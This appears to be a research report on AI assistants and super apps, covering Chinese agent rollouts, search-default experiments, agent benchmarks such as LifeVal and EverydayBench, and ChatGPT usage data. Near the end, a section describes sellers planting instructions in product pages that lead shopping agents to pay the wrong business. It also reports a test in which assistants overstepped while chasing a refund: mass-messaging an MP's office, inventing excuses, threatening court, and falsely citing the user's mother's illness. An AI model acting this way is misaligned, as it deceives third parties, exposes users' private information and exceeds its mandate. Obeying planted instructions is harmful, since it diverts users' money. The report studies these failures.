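*WeChat begins testing Xiaowei as Tencent eyes a Q3 AI rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Tencent was aiming for a full release in the third quarter. Tencent missed that target. In November it still described Xiaowei as a limited test, though a wider one with closer links to mini programs and WeChat's shops. According to 凤凰网's *腾讯张军谈Q3财报* (2026), Tencent's head of public relations said that Xiaowei had reached 30 million daily users, the first such figure the company had given. That is about 2% of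 WeChat's monthly users, but the share is a poor measure of Xiaowei's popularity as long as Tencent restricts who can use it.

Tencent deliberately limited what Xiaowei can do by using a small model that is cheap to run, because it wants to offer the assistant to all of WeChat's users. On a call with investors, Lau acknowledged that Meta's Muse could do more, according to the commentator 卫夕指北 (2026) in *小微日活3000万*. Lau said that even if all 1.4 billion WeChat users had Xiaowei, it would cost less per quarter than Yuanbao did early in the year. He expects Xiaowei to match Muse within 12 to 18 months as computing becomes more efficient.

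Releasing a weak assistant and improving it later would be risky for a company without a super app, because disappointed users might not come back. WeChat's users will keep opening the app to talk to their friends, which gives Tencent time to improve Xiaowei, but they can still use Doubao for harder tasks in the meantime.

Xiaowei also needs the cooperation of the companies that run mini programs. 钛媒体's *小微灰度的第130天*, an article labeled as AI-generated and therefore a weaker source, describes two ways for them to join. A company can let WeChat analyze its mini program and operate the pages. Or it can break the mini program into separate functions, such as finding a shop, choosing a drink and placing an order, and write instructions for Xiaowei on how to combine them. Under WeChat's guidelines, as quoted in the article, Xiaowei can't recommend or use mini programs whose companies do neither.

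If this account is right, Tencent is using the pressure Thompson described. Companies that run mini programs may have to join or miss out on customers who ask Xiaowei. But companies that depend on advertising revenue have the same reason to stay out that Evans gave for Instacart.

卫夕指北 reports that Lau told investors Tencent could charge merchants a fee for matching a user's agent with theirs. He put WeChat's revenue at hundreds of billions of yuan a year and said another 10% or 20% would be considerable. Tencent expects to know within 6 to 12 months whether that is realistic. It has not shown that merchants will pay such fees.

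### What Chinese regulators have done

China's main rules on AI agents in 2026 apply to products that offer sustained emotional interaction. They took effect on July 15, and *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Doubao and Qwen disabled their user-made characters and companions because of them. The rules don't cover productivity agents, so they don't determine whether Doubao may tap buttons in Taobao.

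China is reportedly preparing a mandatory national standard on agent security. According to the 钛媒体 article, it would require clear authorization and a record of the agent's actions. If the user's authorization were enough, ByteDance would have a stronger case for operating apps whose owners had refused. If the app's owner also had to agree, those refusals would gain legal force.

Regulators could instead build on their 2021 order that the big platforms stop blocking one another. That order was largely about links, but an agent also acts inside another company's app, using the customer's account. For now, app owners decide whether to let Doubao in, and ByteDance has agreed to respect their decisions.

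### How much it helps to own the services

| Product | Owner | Users | Access to other services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao | ByteDance | 419 million monthly, September 2026 (DoNews) | Phone version operates apps that have not refused |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 158 million monthly, September 2026 (DoNews) | Alibaba's own services and outside partners |
| Xiaowei | Tencent | 30 million daily, in a limited test (Tencent) | Mini programs in WeChat |

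The monthly and daily figures are not comparable, and DoNews does not name the firm that measured Doubao and Qwen. Still, Doubao's lead over Qwen is large. Its popularity suggests that an assistant can attract a huge audience in a country full of super apps even if it can't order much for its users. Despite that popularity, Tencent and Alibaba did not open their apps to the phone assistant.

These refusals are weak evidence against Thompson's claim that services have to go where the users are, because they apply to the assistant on two Nubia phones, not to the Doubao app with its 419 million users. WeChat loses almost nothing by turning away the owners of those phones. If ByteDance gave all Doubao users the same abilities, a smaller company such as a hotel chain or a food delivery service would have much more to lose by refusing.

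Qwen's advantage was that Alibaba could connect its own shop, wallet and delivery service in one day, without negotiating with anyone. But owning services isn't enough by itself. Tencent owns WeChat, and its assistant Yuanbao still disappointed it. Tencent left errands in WeChat to Xiaowei, while Alibaba put Qwen at the center of its shopping services. The two apps also differed in their models and promotion spending, so two cases aren't enough to tell which difference mattered.

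ByteDance is also less independent than OpenAI. Its app Douyin competes with Taobao for shoppers and with WeChat for people's time, so Alibaba and Tencent had reasons to refuse Doubao that wouldn't apply to an assistant whose owner had no shop or social network. American companies might be more willing to let ChatGPT use their apps. The Chinese refusals are a better guide to how Amazon might treat an assistant from Google or Meta.

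Phone makers have more power in America than in China. ByteDance could find a manufacturer willing to give its assistant deep access to the phone, because Chinese brands compete with one another and most don't own a large shopping or messaging service. On an iPhone, OpenAI would need Apple's permission for that access before it could find out whether apps would refuse to work with its assistant.

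## Experiments on defaults and switching

Apple can benefit from its control of the iPhone without blocking ChatGPT, by making its own assistant the default and relying on people to leave the setting alone. Economists have measured the effect of defaults most closely for search engines. Google spends about $26 billion a year to be the default on browsers and Android phones.

### Paying people to leave Google

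*Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on why Google has about 90% of the search market. People may prefer Google, underestimate its competitors, or never think about their search engine setting. In spring 2024, the researchers recruited American desktop users from Prolific, an online survey panel. Participants installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and 1,461 kept it for the full two months. Before the experiment, 96% used Google for most of their searches.

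The researchers assigned the Google users at random to four groups:

- The control group only learned how to change their bookmarks.
- The active choice group had to say which search engine they wanted as their default and got help with the setting.
- The default change group could earn $10 by making Microsoft's Bing their default for two days. Nobody told them to change it back afterwards.
- The switch bonus group could earn $1, $10 or $25 by using Bing for two weeks. They then had to choose a default without being paid for it.

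The table shows Bing's share of each group's searches, including those of people who turned down the money.

| Group | During the paid period | At the end of the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Control | No payment | About 1% |
| Active choice | No payment | 2.5% |
| Default change | 73% | About 40% |
| Switch bonus | 60% | 22% |

Requiring Google users to choose a search engine made almost no difference, since only 1.2% picked Bing. Offering them $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, which suggests that many had only a weak preference for Google. Even $25 raised Bing's share to only 74%, so others had a strong preference.

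Of the people who switched to Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when they had to choose again. The switchers differed from the active choice group mainly in having used Bing. In an exit survey of people who stayed with Bing, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it.

Of those who accepted $10 to change their default for two days, 46% were still using Bing two months later. Of those remaining users, 38% said they wanted to keep it, while 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or thought it was too much effort.

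Allcott and colleagues used these results to estimate a model of the market. In the model, some users never reconsider their default, and the rest choose the search engine they expect to like better, after accounting for the cost of switching. The estimated switching cost was less than a cent, and the estimated share of users who never reconsider was 34% (95% confidence interval 20% to 41%).

If p is the share of people who would choose Bing after trying it, making Bing the default gives it a share of about

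φ + (1 − φ)p

Among Chrome users, p was 18%, compared with about 3% for people who had not tried Bing. If Bing were the default, it would therefore get 34% of Chrome users plus 18% of the other 66%, or about 46% in total.

The model also separates the reasons for Google's lead. It leaves out smaller search engines and starts with Bing at 11% of American desktop search. If everybody paid attention and could switch without effort, but kept the same beliefs about quality, Bing's share would hardly change. Correcting those beliefs alone would raise it to about 20%, and making all three changes would raise it to 24%. About three quarters of people would still use Google because they prefer it.

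Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default in every browser would cut Google's share to about 50%. The average user would lose the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing through inattention. If people instead had to choose a search engine after using Bing for two weeks, Google would keep a 74% share and users would lose almost nothing.

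The researchers also made Bing worse for some participants by reversing the order of its results. These people rated Bing lower, but its share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the true effect could be anything from zero to about 9 points. This weakly supports Siegler's view that an adequate assistant can win if it is the easiest to reach.

The participants were younger and better educated than American adults in general, and people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to switch for $10. Three of the researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and one has consulted for Google in litigation.

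### Choice screens in Europe

In 2020, Google began showing Android users in Europe a screen that required them to choose a search engine. DuckDuckGo, a competitor that hoped to gain from such screens, had tested a similar menu on 12,000 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. The company predicted that Google would lose 16% to 22% of its share of mobile search in those countries, according to Axios' *Google rival's study urges letting mobile users pick search defaults* (2020).

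The measured effect in Europe was much smaller. Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2025), in *Competition and Defaults in Online Search*, compared countries before and after the change and found that Google lost less than 1 percentage point of market share there. It lost more than 10 points in Russia and in Turkey, where regulators had also intervened.

In Europe, people saw the choice screen only when they set up a new phone. In an earlier version of the paper, Decarolis, Li and Paternollo (2023) estimated that showing it on every Android phone would have made a difference of about 3 points. Russia showed its screen to all Android users, and one of the two alternatives to Google was Yandex, a popular Russian search engine. Turkey had no choice screen, but its competition authority required Google to let phone makers choose another default, and Huawei chose Yandex. These cases suggest that a default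 is easier to overturn when people already know a strong competitor, or when the phone maker changes the setting for them.

The European Union's Digital Markets Act extended choice screens to iPhones in March 2024. Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, compared daily use of the Firefox browser in the EU with its use in 43 other countries. From the fifteenth month onward, Firefox use was 113% higher on Apple's mobile devices and 12% higher on Android than it would have been without the law.

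Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, found much less change in the market as a whole, using StatCounter's counts of page views on more than 1.5 million websites. The law reduced Google's share of mobile search, which was above 95%, by about 0.6 percentage points. Chrome lost 1.8 points of the browser market, and neither Firefox nor Opera gained as much as half a point.

Both findings can be right, because Firefox started with few users on iPhones. Between 2022 and 2025 it averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple's mobile devices across the EU, so even doubling that number would barely change the market. Vasquez Duque's data also end in early 2025, when the effect on Firefox was still growing.

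The design of the choice screens probably explains some of the difference between iPhones and Android phones. Apple showed its screen to existing users when they opened Safari. It later removed the "Not Now" button and put a newly chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. Google showed its screen mainly on new Android phones, and Chrome usually stayed in that position.

Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data for Akesson and colleagues' study and employs two of the researchers. Their estimate is still more reliable than Mozilla's own claims because it uses a comparison with other countries. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that people chose Firefox more than six million times on these screens. But Akesson and colleagues estimate that the law raised total mobile use of Firefox by 26%, or roughly a million daily users. Many of the selections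 must therefore have come from people who already used Firefox, used it only occasionally or stopped using it.

The law also requires companies to offer a choice of virtual assistants, as Vasquez Duque points out. But a choice screen can help the better-known product instead of the challenger. When Allcott and colleagues made Bing users choose a search engine, 14% switched to Google. ChatGPT may be better known than Siri, even on phones where Siri is the default, so a choice screen for assistants could help OpenAI more than browser choice screens have helped Mozilla.

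### Experiments with AI search and chat

Google can make AI the default within its own search engine. Search Engine Journal's *People Aren't Leaving Google For AI. They're Using Both* describes a week-long experiment in which Stephanie Wang and colleagues recruited 1,100 American Chrome users and sent nearly all of one group's Google searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational version of search. This group started about one fewer search session a day, from an average of four. The share who used Bing, DuckDuckGo or Yahoo rose by 11 percentage points, and people rated Google as less trustworthy and less useful.

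Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, also sent one group to AI Mode. Many dropped out of the study, and some installed other browser extensions to get around the change. Bing's results page looks much like Google's, so people can stay on it without much thought, but they seem to notice when a conversation replaces the list of links. A company that forces an assistant on its users may therefore keep fewer of them than the Bing experiment suggests.

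People resisted AI less when it was added to the usual search page. Agarwal and Sen hid AI Overviews, the summaries above Google's results, from another group for two weeks. When a summary appeared, it reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% but had no measurable effect on ad clicks or the number of searches. People who saw the summaries were no more satisfied than those who didn't. Websites lose visitors under this design, but Google appears to remain the place where people start their searches and to keep its advertising, at least in the short run.

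A super app built around a chat would also have to help people who don't know exactly what they want. In *Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?*, Allu and Kagan (2026) asked people in New York and New Jersey to choose from several thousand live events. One group used menus and a simple search box, another used an AI chat, and a third had both menus and AI. Some participants could win tickets to the event they chose, which gave them a reason to choose carefully.

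People who had only the chat took 26% longer than the others and valued their chosen event less. Those who had the chat as well as the menus and simple search box were willing to pay about 22% more for their event than the chat-only group, but they did no better than people who had just the menus and search box. Newer AI models did not improve the results.

Allu and Kagan attribute the chat's poor performance to two problems. Without a menu, people asked only for the kinds of event they already had in mind, some of which weren't available. People also put so much effort into writing requests that they tended to take one of the first suggestions. But those looking for a particular artist, team or venue did as well with the chat as with the menus.

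This supports putting menus and small apps inside an assistant, as OpenAI has done, instead of relying on conversation alone. But the chat could draw only on the event listings. An assistant that knew someone's calendar and tastes might suggest events they wouldn't have thought of.

Search Engine Journal reports that a Bocconi University study found a 9.4% fall in conventional searches after OpenAI gave more people access to web search in ChatGPT, compared with similar households that had not used ChatGPT or Claude. The fall was 4.9% when the study compared existing ChatGPT users who got access at different times. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) used Gemini users as the comparison and found no clear fall, although the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. Some of the 9.4% fall may therefore reflect differences between people who adopt AI and people who don't.

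Random assignment avoids this problem and can show how one change affects a particular choice over days or weeks. It is less suited to studying how people change the way they do whole tasks. If someone asks an agent to arrange a vacation, they may never make the hotel search that Google and Bing would have competed for. An experiment that measures only each search engine's share would not detect that lost search. An experiment with a few hundred participants also can't show how hotels would respond if millions of people used agents.

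Researchers could also estimate the monetary value of an assistant's memory by paying ChatGPT users to try Gemini and letting only some of them transfer their history. This looks practical, since Mittal, Blodgett and Liao (2026) assigned people to use either ChatGPT or Google for informal learning over eight days.

### What the default might be worth to Siri

Consider iPhone owners who now take their everyday requests to ChatGPT. Apple's default affects only requests that begin somewhere Apple controls, such as the button that opens Siri. Someone who taps the ChatGPT icon avoids it. If r is the share of requests that begin where Apple controls the default, Siri's share of all these requests would be

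r × [φ + (1 − φ)p]

φ is again the share of people who never reconsider the default, and p is the share who would prefer Siri after trying it. Suppose φ is 34%, as it was for search engines, and Siri can handle all the requests. The values of r are guesses. The table sets p at 18%, the figure for Bing, and at 50%, which would fit Evans's view that assistants are becoming hard to tell apart.

| Requests that begin where Apple controls the default | Siri's share if 18% prefer it | Siri's share if 50% prefer it |
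|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11% | 17% |
| 75% | 34% | 50% |

Siri would take between about a tenth and a half of the requests. The confidence interval for φ widens that range slightly, to between 9% and 53%. Even the low end could be too high if people notice a change of assistant as readily as they noticed AI Mode.

In this example, Siri's share depends more on where requests begin than on which assistant people prefer. Raising r from 25% to 75% triples Siri's share, while raising p from 18% to 50% increases the share by less than half. Apple could raise r by putting Siri in more places on the phone, and OpenAI could lower r by giving people reasons to open ChatGPT directly.

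The estimate of φ comes from desktop computers, and people may pay more or less attention to defaults on phones. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes an experiment that changes the default search engine on people's iPhones and later checks whether they have kept it. Doing the same with the button that opens Siri would give a more direct estimate.

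## Tests of whether agents can run consumer errands

The estimate of Siri's share assumes that Siri can handle every request people bring to it, which no assistant can do yet. Test results for even the best assistants depend a good deal on who writes the test and what counts as success.

### OpenAI's own test

In November 2026 OpenAI released LifeVal, a set of 169 everyday errands. In one example from 凤凰网's *今天，OpenAI发布AGI新标准！价值1.7万亿美元，接管全球80亿人类* (2026), a user wants a full-time nanny who knows first aid, doesn't smoke and charges $25 to $30 an hour, and asks the assistant to pick three candidates from a pile of résumés. In another, a user wants to use credit card points to fly from Chicago to Geneva on March 9 with at most one stop.

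*LifeVal* (Yang, Proehl and colleagues, 2026) requires the person who writes an errand to have done it several times in real life and lived with the results for more than a year. That person supplies their past ChatGPT conversations, any files the agent needs, and a rubric that lists what a good result must contain and how many points each item is worth. The agent works on simulated websites, where it can fill in forms and make purchases without affecting anyone.

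When the agent stops, another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6, scores each item. It also has access to what changed on the simulated sites, so an agent gets no credit for an application it only claims to have sent. A second grader gives zero to any attempt that used a back door in the simulation. People also graded 30 of the attempts, and their average score was 83.6%, compared with 84.2% from GPT-5.6.

The scores for each model are from *OpenAI, 사람의 일상 과제를 대신 처리하는 능력을 재기 위한 LifeVal 벤치마크* (박, 2026), which extracted them from OpenAI's charts. All the models ran at the same high reasoning-effort setting.

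| Model | Released | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 77.4% |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 80.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 80.6% |

These are average scores, so GPT-6 Astra did not necessarily finish 80.6% of the errands. An agent that gathers everything for a benefits application but never submits it might still earn most of the points. Yang and colleagues found that "required action not completed" and reports that it could not find or verify something both became more common failures with GPT-6 Astra.

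Most of the improvement came between December and March. At the highest setting, GPT-5.6 scored 82.6% at an estimated $9.65 per attempt, and GPT-6 Astra scored 82.5% at $20.04. These are the prices OpenAI would charge a developer for the computing, and GPT-6 Astra's is about the same as a month's basic ChatGPT subscription.

OpenAI wrote LifeVal, supplied the grader and tested only its own models. According to 박, the company also used it over the past year to decide what to improve, so its models may have got better at these errands than at others like them. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 发布 LifeVal 基准*, points out that outsiders have neither the full set of tasks nor the scoring code. The simulated websites also admit every agent, unlike the 151 Chinese apps that refused Doubao, so at best LifeVal shows what an agent can do when every business cooperates.

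One of its findings is unfavorable to OpenAI, which makes it more credible. Yang and colleagues looked at rubric items that depended on a single source of personal information. The model met 56% of the items based on the errand's own notes, but 33% of those based only on the user's past conversations. When the researchers moved facts from the notes into old conversations, the model's rate on the notes items fell from 56% to 42%. They also found that whenever the model fully met an item supposedly based on past conversations, it could have found the answer somewhere else or guessed it from a conversation's title.

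The model made poor use of the user's past conversations, which weakens Balfour's argument about memory, at least for now. It did somewhat better with short saved memories, at 48%, but a user could easily copy a few of those to a rival.

OpenAI chose the errands using a survey that asked Americans how much they would have paid in 2025 for a perfect digital assistant's help with various activities. The answers of the 1,826 people who passed all the comprehension and attention checks come to about $1.7 trillion a year when scaled up to the whole country. Household matters such as managing money and arranging repairs account for $505 billion of this, while shopping accounts for $81 billion, or less than 5%. An assistant could therefore become very valuable to people without taking many sales from Amazon.

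The total of roughly $6,400 per person is not a revenue forecast, because it adds up separate answers about 148 kinds of activity and nobody had to say whether they would pay for all of them together. The answers were also about an imagined assistant that never made mistakes.

### Tests by other researchers

Researchers from Stanford and several other universities, and a few from Google Research and the company flowith AI, published a stricter test the same month. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave 77 tasks on the live web to 23 agents, each a combination of a model and the software that runs it. The tasks cover shopping, travel and local services, but also research and business.

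Many everyday requests have more than one good answer, so Huang and colleagues judge results against set conditions rather than against a single correct answer. If the task is to find a studio apartment, any studio is acceptable if the costs add up, stay within the user's limits and match the listing page the agent cites. A grader based on GPT-5.4 scores each part of the result from 1 to 5. The agent passes the task only if the overall score is at least 85% and no part scores below 3.

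Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 came first with 42 passes out of 77 (55%). GPT-6 Astra passed 38 (49%), a difference that could be due to chance. The pass rate across all 23 agents was 32%.

The model that scored 81% on OpenAI's test passed only half of the tasks on this one. The tasks are different, but the scoring rule probably explains much of the gap, because an agent can get most of an errand right and still fail it. Huang and colleagues graded one agent's work five times and gave it about 86% of the points each time, yet no agent passed more than 55% of the tasks.

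Most of the flaws were small. Among four of the strongest agents, 57% of the parts lost at least a point, but nearly three quarters of those lost only one. The most common research error was adding a detail that the cited page did not support. A few errors were worse. One user planned to buy a cabin near Asheville, North Carolina, and rent it to vacationers, and asked for a quick look at the market. GPT-6 Sol never checked whether local rules allowed such rentals. Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model, returned five offers from the same retailer when asked to compare prices for a sneaker at the brand's own store and major retailers.

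These tasks end with a recommendation, a plan or a file, so they don't test whether an agent can complete a checkout. *MyPCBench* comes closer, with 184 assistant tasks on a simulated computer with 17 web applications, all set up for one fictional person. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.4%. In *The AI Consumer Index (ACE)* (2025), which covers shopping, food, gaming and home projects, GPT-5 scored highest, at 56.1%.

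Agents may have improved over the year despite these similar scores. The models and tasks differ, and people who write such tests tend to look for tasks that the best models still fail. LifeVal's reviewers, for instance, checked that each errand was difficult enough. LifeVal's own scores are better evidence of progress because OpenAI gave the same errands to successive models, though OpenAI had also been training towards that test.

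The startup Wajo measured whether an agent does things the user never agreed to, which the other tests mostly leave out. Wajo's *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) reports that the company's own assistant, Fo, completed 71% of errands and had a "trust" rate of 94%. If ordinary errands were as hard as the ones in this test, Fo would overstep about twice a month for someone who gave it one errand a day. Wajo also placed Muse on its chart, but based that placement on judgment rather than testing.

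### How small errors add up

The failures in MyPCBench were mostly in long tasks that involved many applications. This is what we'd expect even from an agent that rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that ordering the groceries takes 20 steps, such as finding the right coffee, choosing the delivery slot and entering the address. If each step succeeds with a probability of 0.98, independently of the others, the whole order succeeds with a probability of

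0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67

One order in three goes wrong, although the agent gets 49 steps out of 50 right.

Checking changes this a great deal. If the agent notices a share d of its errors and tries those steps once more, each step succeeds with a probability of

0.98 + 0.02 × d × 0.98

| Share of errors noticed | Chance that all 20 steps succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 50% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% |
| All | 99% |

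An agent that catches nine in ten of its errors therefore finishes more orders than one that makes half as many errors but catches none, which would finish about 82%. But the table is optimistic in assuming that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. An agent that misreads a confusing page will probably misread it again. Some steps are also dangerous to repeat. Before retrying a payment, for example, the agent has to find out whether the first one went through, or the customer may be charged twice.

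The user can also check the basket before paying. This can catch mistakes from every earlier step at once, which is a good reason for agents to ask for approval then. But the agent has to save the user more time than the check takes.

Suppose an order takes 10 minutes in the grocer's app, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 2. If the agent gets 55% of orders right and the user notices every failure and starts over in the app, the average order takes 2 + 0.45 × 10 = 6.5 minutes. The agent is then faster than the app on average, even though it fails on almost half of orders. But if the user misses the failure in 10% of all orders, and each of these takes an hour to sort out later, the average rises to 2 + 0.35 × 10 + 0.1 × 60 = 11.5 minutes, which is slower than using the app.

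Errors that people don't notice may matter more than the overall success rate. If so, the unsupported details in EverydayBench are more worrying than their small effect on the scores implies, because a user would have to open the cited page to find them. This also suggests that agents will replace apps first for errands where a mistake is obvious and does little harm, such as finding a recipe, and later for booking flights.

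An agent's own running time matters less if it works in the background. The leading agents in EverydayBench needed about five to eight minutes per task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model took roughly 40 minutes per task on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, down from 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Few people would watch a screen for that long to order groceries, but they might let an agent search for an apartment.

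### What agents buy

An agent can complete a purchase without errors and still choose badly. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop to find out what influences an agent's choice. They randomly varied the products' positions on the page, prices, ratings, review counts and labels, and had agents buy one product.

The agents tended to choose cheaper and better-rated products, as people do, but the weight they gave to price and ratings varied sharply from model to model. All of them favored products in the top row of the page, though the column they favored differed by model. They were less likely to buy a product labeled as sponsored and more likely to buy one with the shop's endorsement. Small changes to a product's description, written to appeal to AI buyers, could greatly increase its share of sales.

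The models tested were from 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the effect sizes are now mostly of historical interest, but the design is still useful for testing current agents. If current agents also avoid sponsored products, Amazon will find it hard to sell advertising aimed at the people who use them. But if they favor products a shop endorses, Amazon could keep much of its influence over what sells, and perhaps charge for it.

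In *Magentic Marketplace*, Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents looked for services such as restaurant meals and home repairs, and businesses' agents answered their questions and made offers. Under ideal search conditions, the top models came close to the best possible result for customers. They did worse when they had more businesses to consider. All the models also strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable for businesses as offering something better.

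An agent that takes the first offer, unlike the one in Guo and colleagues' model, would do little to make sellers compete on price or quality. It would also give power to whoever decides which seller it contacts first.

The Microsoft experiment also used models that have since been replaced by newer ones, and EverydayBench doesn't show whether today's agents still favor the first offer. Its results do suggest that agents still have difficulty comparing things. The best pass rate was 48% for comparison tasks, 67% for planning, and 77% for making documents and tools.

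### Agents that others mislead and agents that go too far

Sellers can also try to deceive an agent by disguising instructions as information in a product description or web page, for example telling it to prefer one seller. Bansal and colleagues found that some models ignored such manipulation while others sent customers' money to the wrong business. Louck (2026), in *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms*, tested eight models and similarly found that planted text misled some almost every time and others never.

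Several of the easily misled models were cheap, which matters for companies that want to offer free agents to hundreds of millions of people. But a small Claude model resisted, so cheap models aren't necessarily easy to mislead. Most of the eight models were also old by the time the paper came out. Louck found other weaknesses, in the systems that connect agents, sellers and payments, that a better model would not fix. Shops and payment companies that worry about fraud therefore have a reason to be careful about agents, apart from protecting their advertising.

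An agent may also cause trouble by trying too hard, even when nobody misleads it. Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026) describes a test in which six assistants had to recover £350 for a train ticket after the claims deadline. The assistants could read the real web, but the testers intercepted every message the assistants sent and supplied simulated replies.

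In 15 simulated days, Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages, 50 of them to a member of parliament's office. Claude Fable 5.1 told five organizations that the user's mother was ill and falsely blamed her illness for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for why the user could not complete a bank's identity checks. Three of the assistants threatened to go to court.

This is a single errand designed to be impossible, so it is weak evidence of how often agents behave like this. But it does show a harm that success rates don't measure. Even if Fable had recovered the money, the user might rather have lost £350 than have five organizations know about her mother's health. Better training may help. OpenAI reports that, in a test of whether models go beyond what they are allowed to do when a task is hard or impossible, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra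 never did.

### Muse and Dots in use

Reviewers have compared Meta's Muse with Dots, OpenAI's agents that keep working in the background. Their reports are anecdotal, but they involve real accounts and websites, unlike most of the tests. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026) reports that voice commands failed on stage during the launch of Dots in September.

In *I tested Meta Muse and ChatGPT Dots*, Radochia (2026) had both agents search eBay several times a day for old electronics, look through his email for anything important, and plan a drive to Florida. Both did well. Muse found several emails he had missed and picked hotels within his budget, and he bought a few things it had found on eBay.

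Muse took him to the reservation pages of the hotels he wanted, but he wrote that he "wouldn't quite trust" it to complete the bookings. His review therefore covers finding and planning, but not whether either agent can reliably pay.

Radochia thought his Dot was the more versatile of the two, mainly because it knew about his other ChatGPT conversations and coding projects and could manage them for him. Balfour expects memory to provide this kind of advantage. LifeVal's models made poor use of old conversations, but ongoing projects may be easier for an agent to use than a fact mentioned once, months ago.

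He still decided to stay with Muse for now. Muse was free, while Dots required a subscription of at least $100 a month, and he acknowledged that the price difference affected his judgment. OpenAI opened Dots to $20-a-month subscribers in December, Fortune reported, so he might now choose differently. With either agent, eBay and the hotels would still make the sale, but he no longer had to start his search on their sites.

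## Usage records and surveys

Radochia looked for errands to give his agents, but most people use assistants for advice, information and writing. The most detailed evidence of this comes from OpenAI.

### What people ask ChatGPT for

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled about 1.1 million conversations on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025 and took one message from each. Most of the researchers worked at OpenAI, but none of them read the messages. Software removed personal details, and a language model then put each message into one of 24 categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context because a message such as "10 more" is impossible to classify on its own. The sample excluded users under 18, deleted conversations and people who had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages.

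By mid-2025, about 29% of messages were requests for practical guidance, such as tutoring or how-to advice. Another 24% were requests for information, and 24% were requests for help with writing. Work-related messages made up 27% of the total, down from 47% a year earlier.

Questions about products to buy made up about 2% of messages, or more than 50 million a day. The consultancy Bain found that shopping's share rose from 7.8% to 9.8% between January and June 2025 in a sample of prompts from the market research firm Sensor Tower. Bain's figures may be higher partly because of how shopping is defined, since a question about which running shoes suit flat feet could be classified as shopping or health advice. Both sources count messages, whether or not the user bought anything.

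Chatterji and colleagues also sorted messages by what the user wanted, classing 49% as "Asking", 40% as "Doing" and 11% as "Expressing". "Doing" mostly means producing something, such as a letter or a picture. None of the 24 categories covers booking or paying, so these records can't show how many people use ChatGPT to run errands.

OpenAI has since used the same instructions to classify a million messages a month, up to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reviews the results.

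| Share of consumer messages | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Programming, math and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Related to work (any topic) | 51.6% | 32.2% |

*ChatGPT Data* (Southern, 2026) reports that information seeking accounts for about a fifth of messages and has grown less than the earlier data showed. The share of messages sent by people aged 18 to 24 fell from 39.3% in July 2024 to 30.6% in September 2026, while the share from people aged 65 and over tripled to 2.7%.

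OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers only personal accounts and excludes Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, so some of the fall in programming may come from people moving to Codex. Even so, ChatGPT has become more of an everyday product. This fits the first premise of the strategic argument, that people bring more of their needs to one assistant, although most of those needs can be met with an answer.

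People use some of the other assistants differently. Computer and mathematical tasks made up 35% of conversations with Claude in February 2026, according to Anthropic figures in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *ShareChat* (2025), which studied conversations that users had chosen to make public, classified 34% of messages to ChatGPT as information seeking, compared with 38% for Gemini, 43% for xAI's Grok and 63% for Perplexity, an assistant built for search. The ChatGPT figure is well above OpenAI's own, so shared conversations are probably not typical. They still give some reason to think that Gemini's users also use it largely to find information.

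### How many people use assistants, and how often

ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying users in early December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had 900 million weekly users, 50 million individual subscribers and 9 million paying business users. If the December count of paying users includes business users, the share of users who pay rose from about 6.5% to a little over 8%. Evans had put the share at 5%.

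Growth may have slowed in the fall. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave a figure of 1.2 billion users on September 29, and the company was still using it in December. Adam Fry, who leads ChatGPT's consumer product, also gave that figure in early November, describing it as a rise from 1 billion in two months. Because these figures are rounded, they would not show an increase of a few tens of millions.

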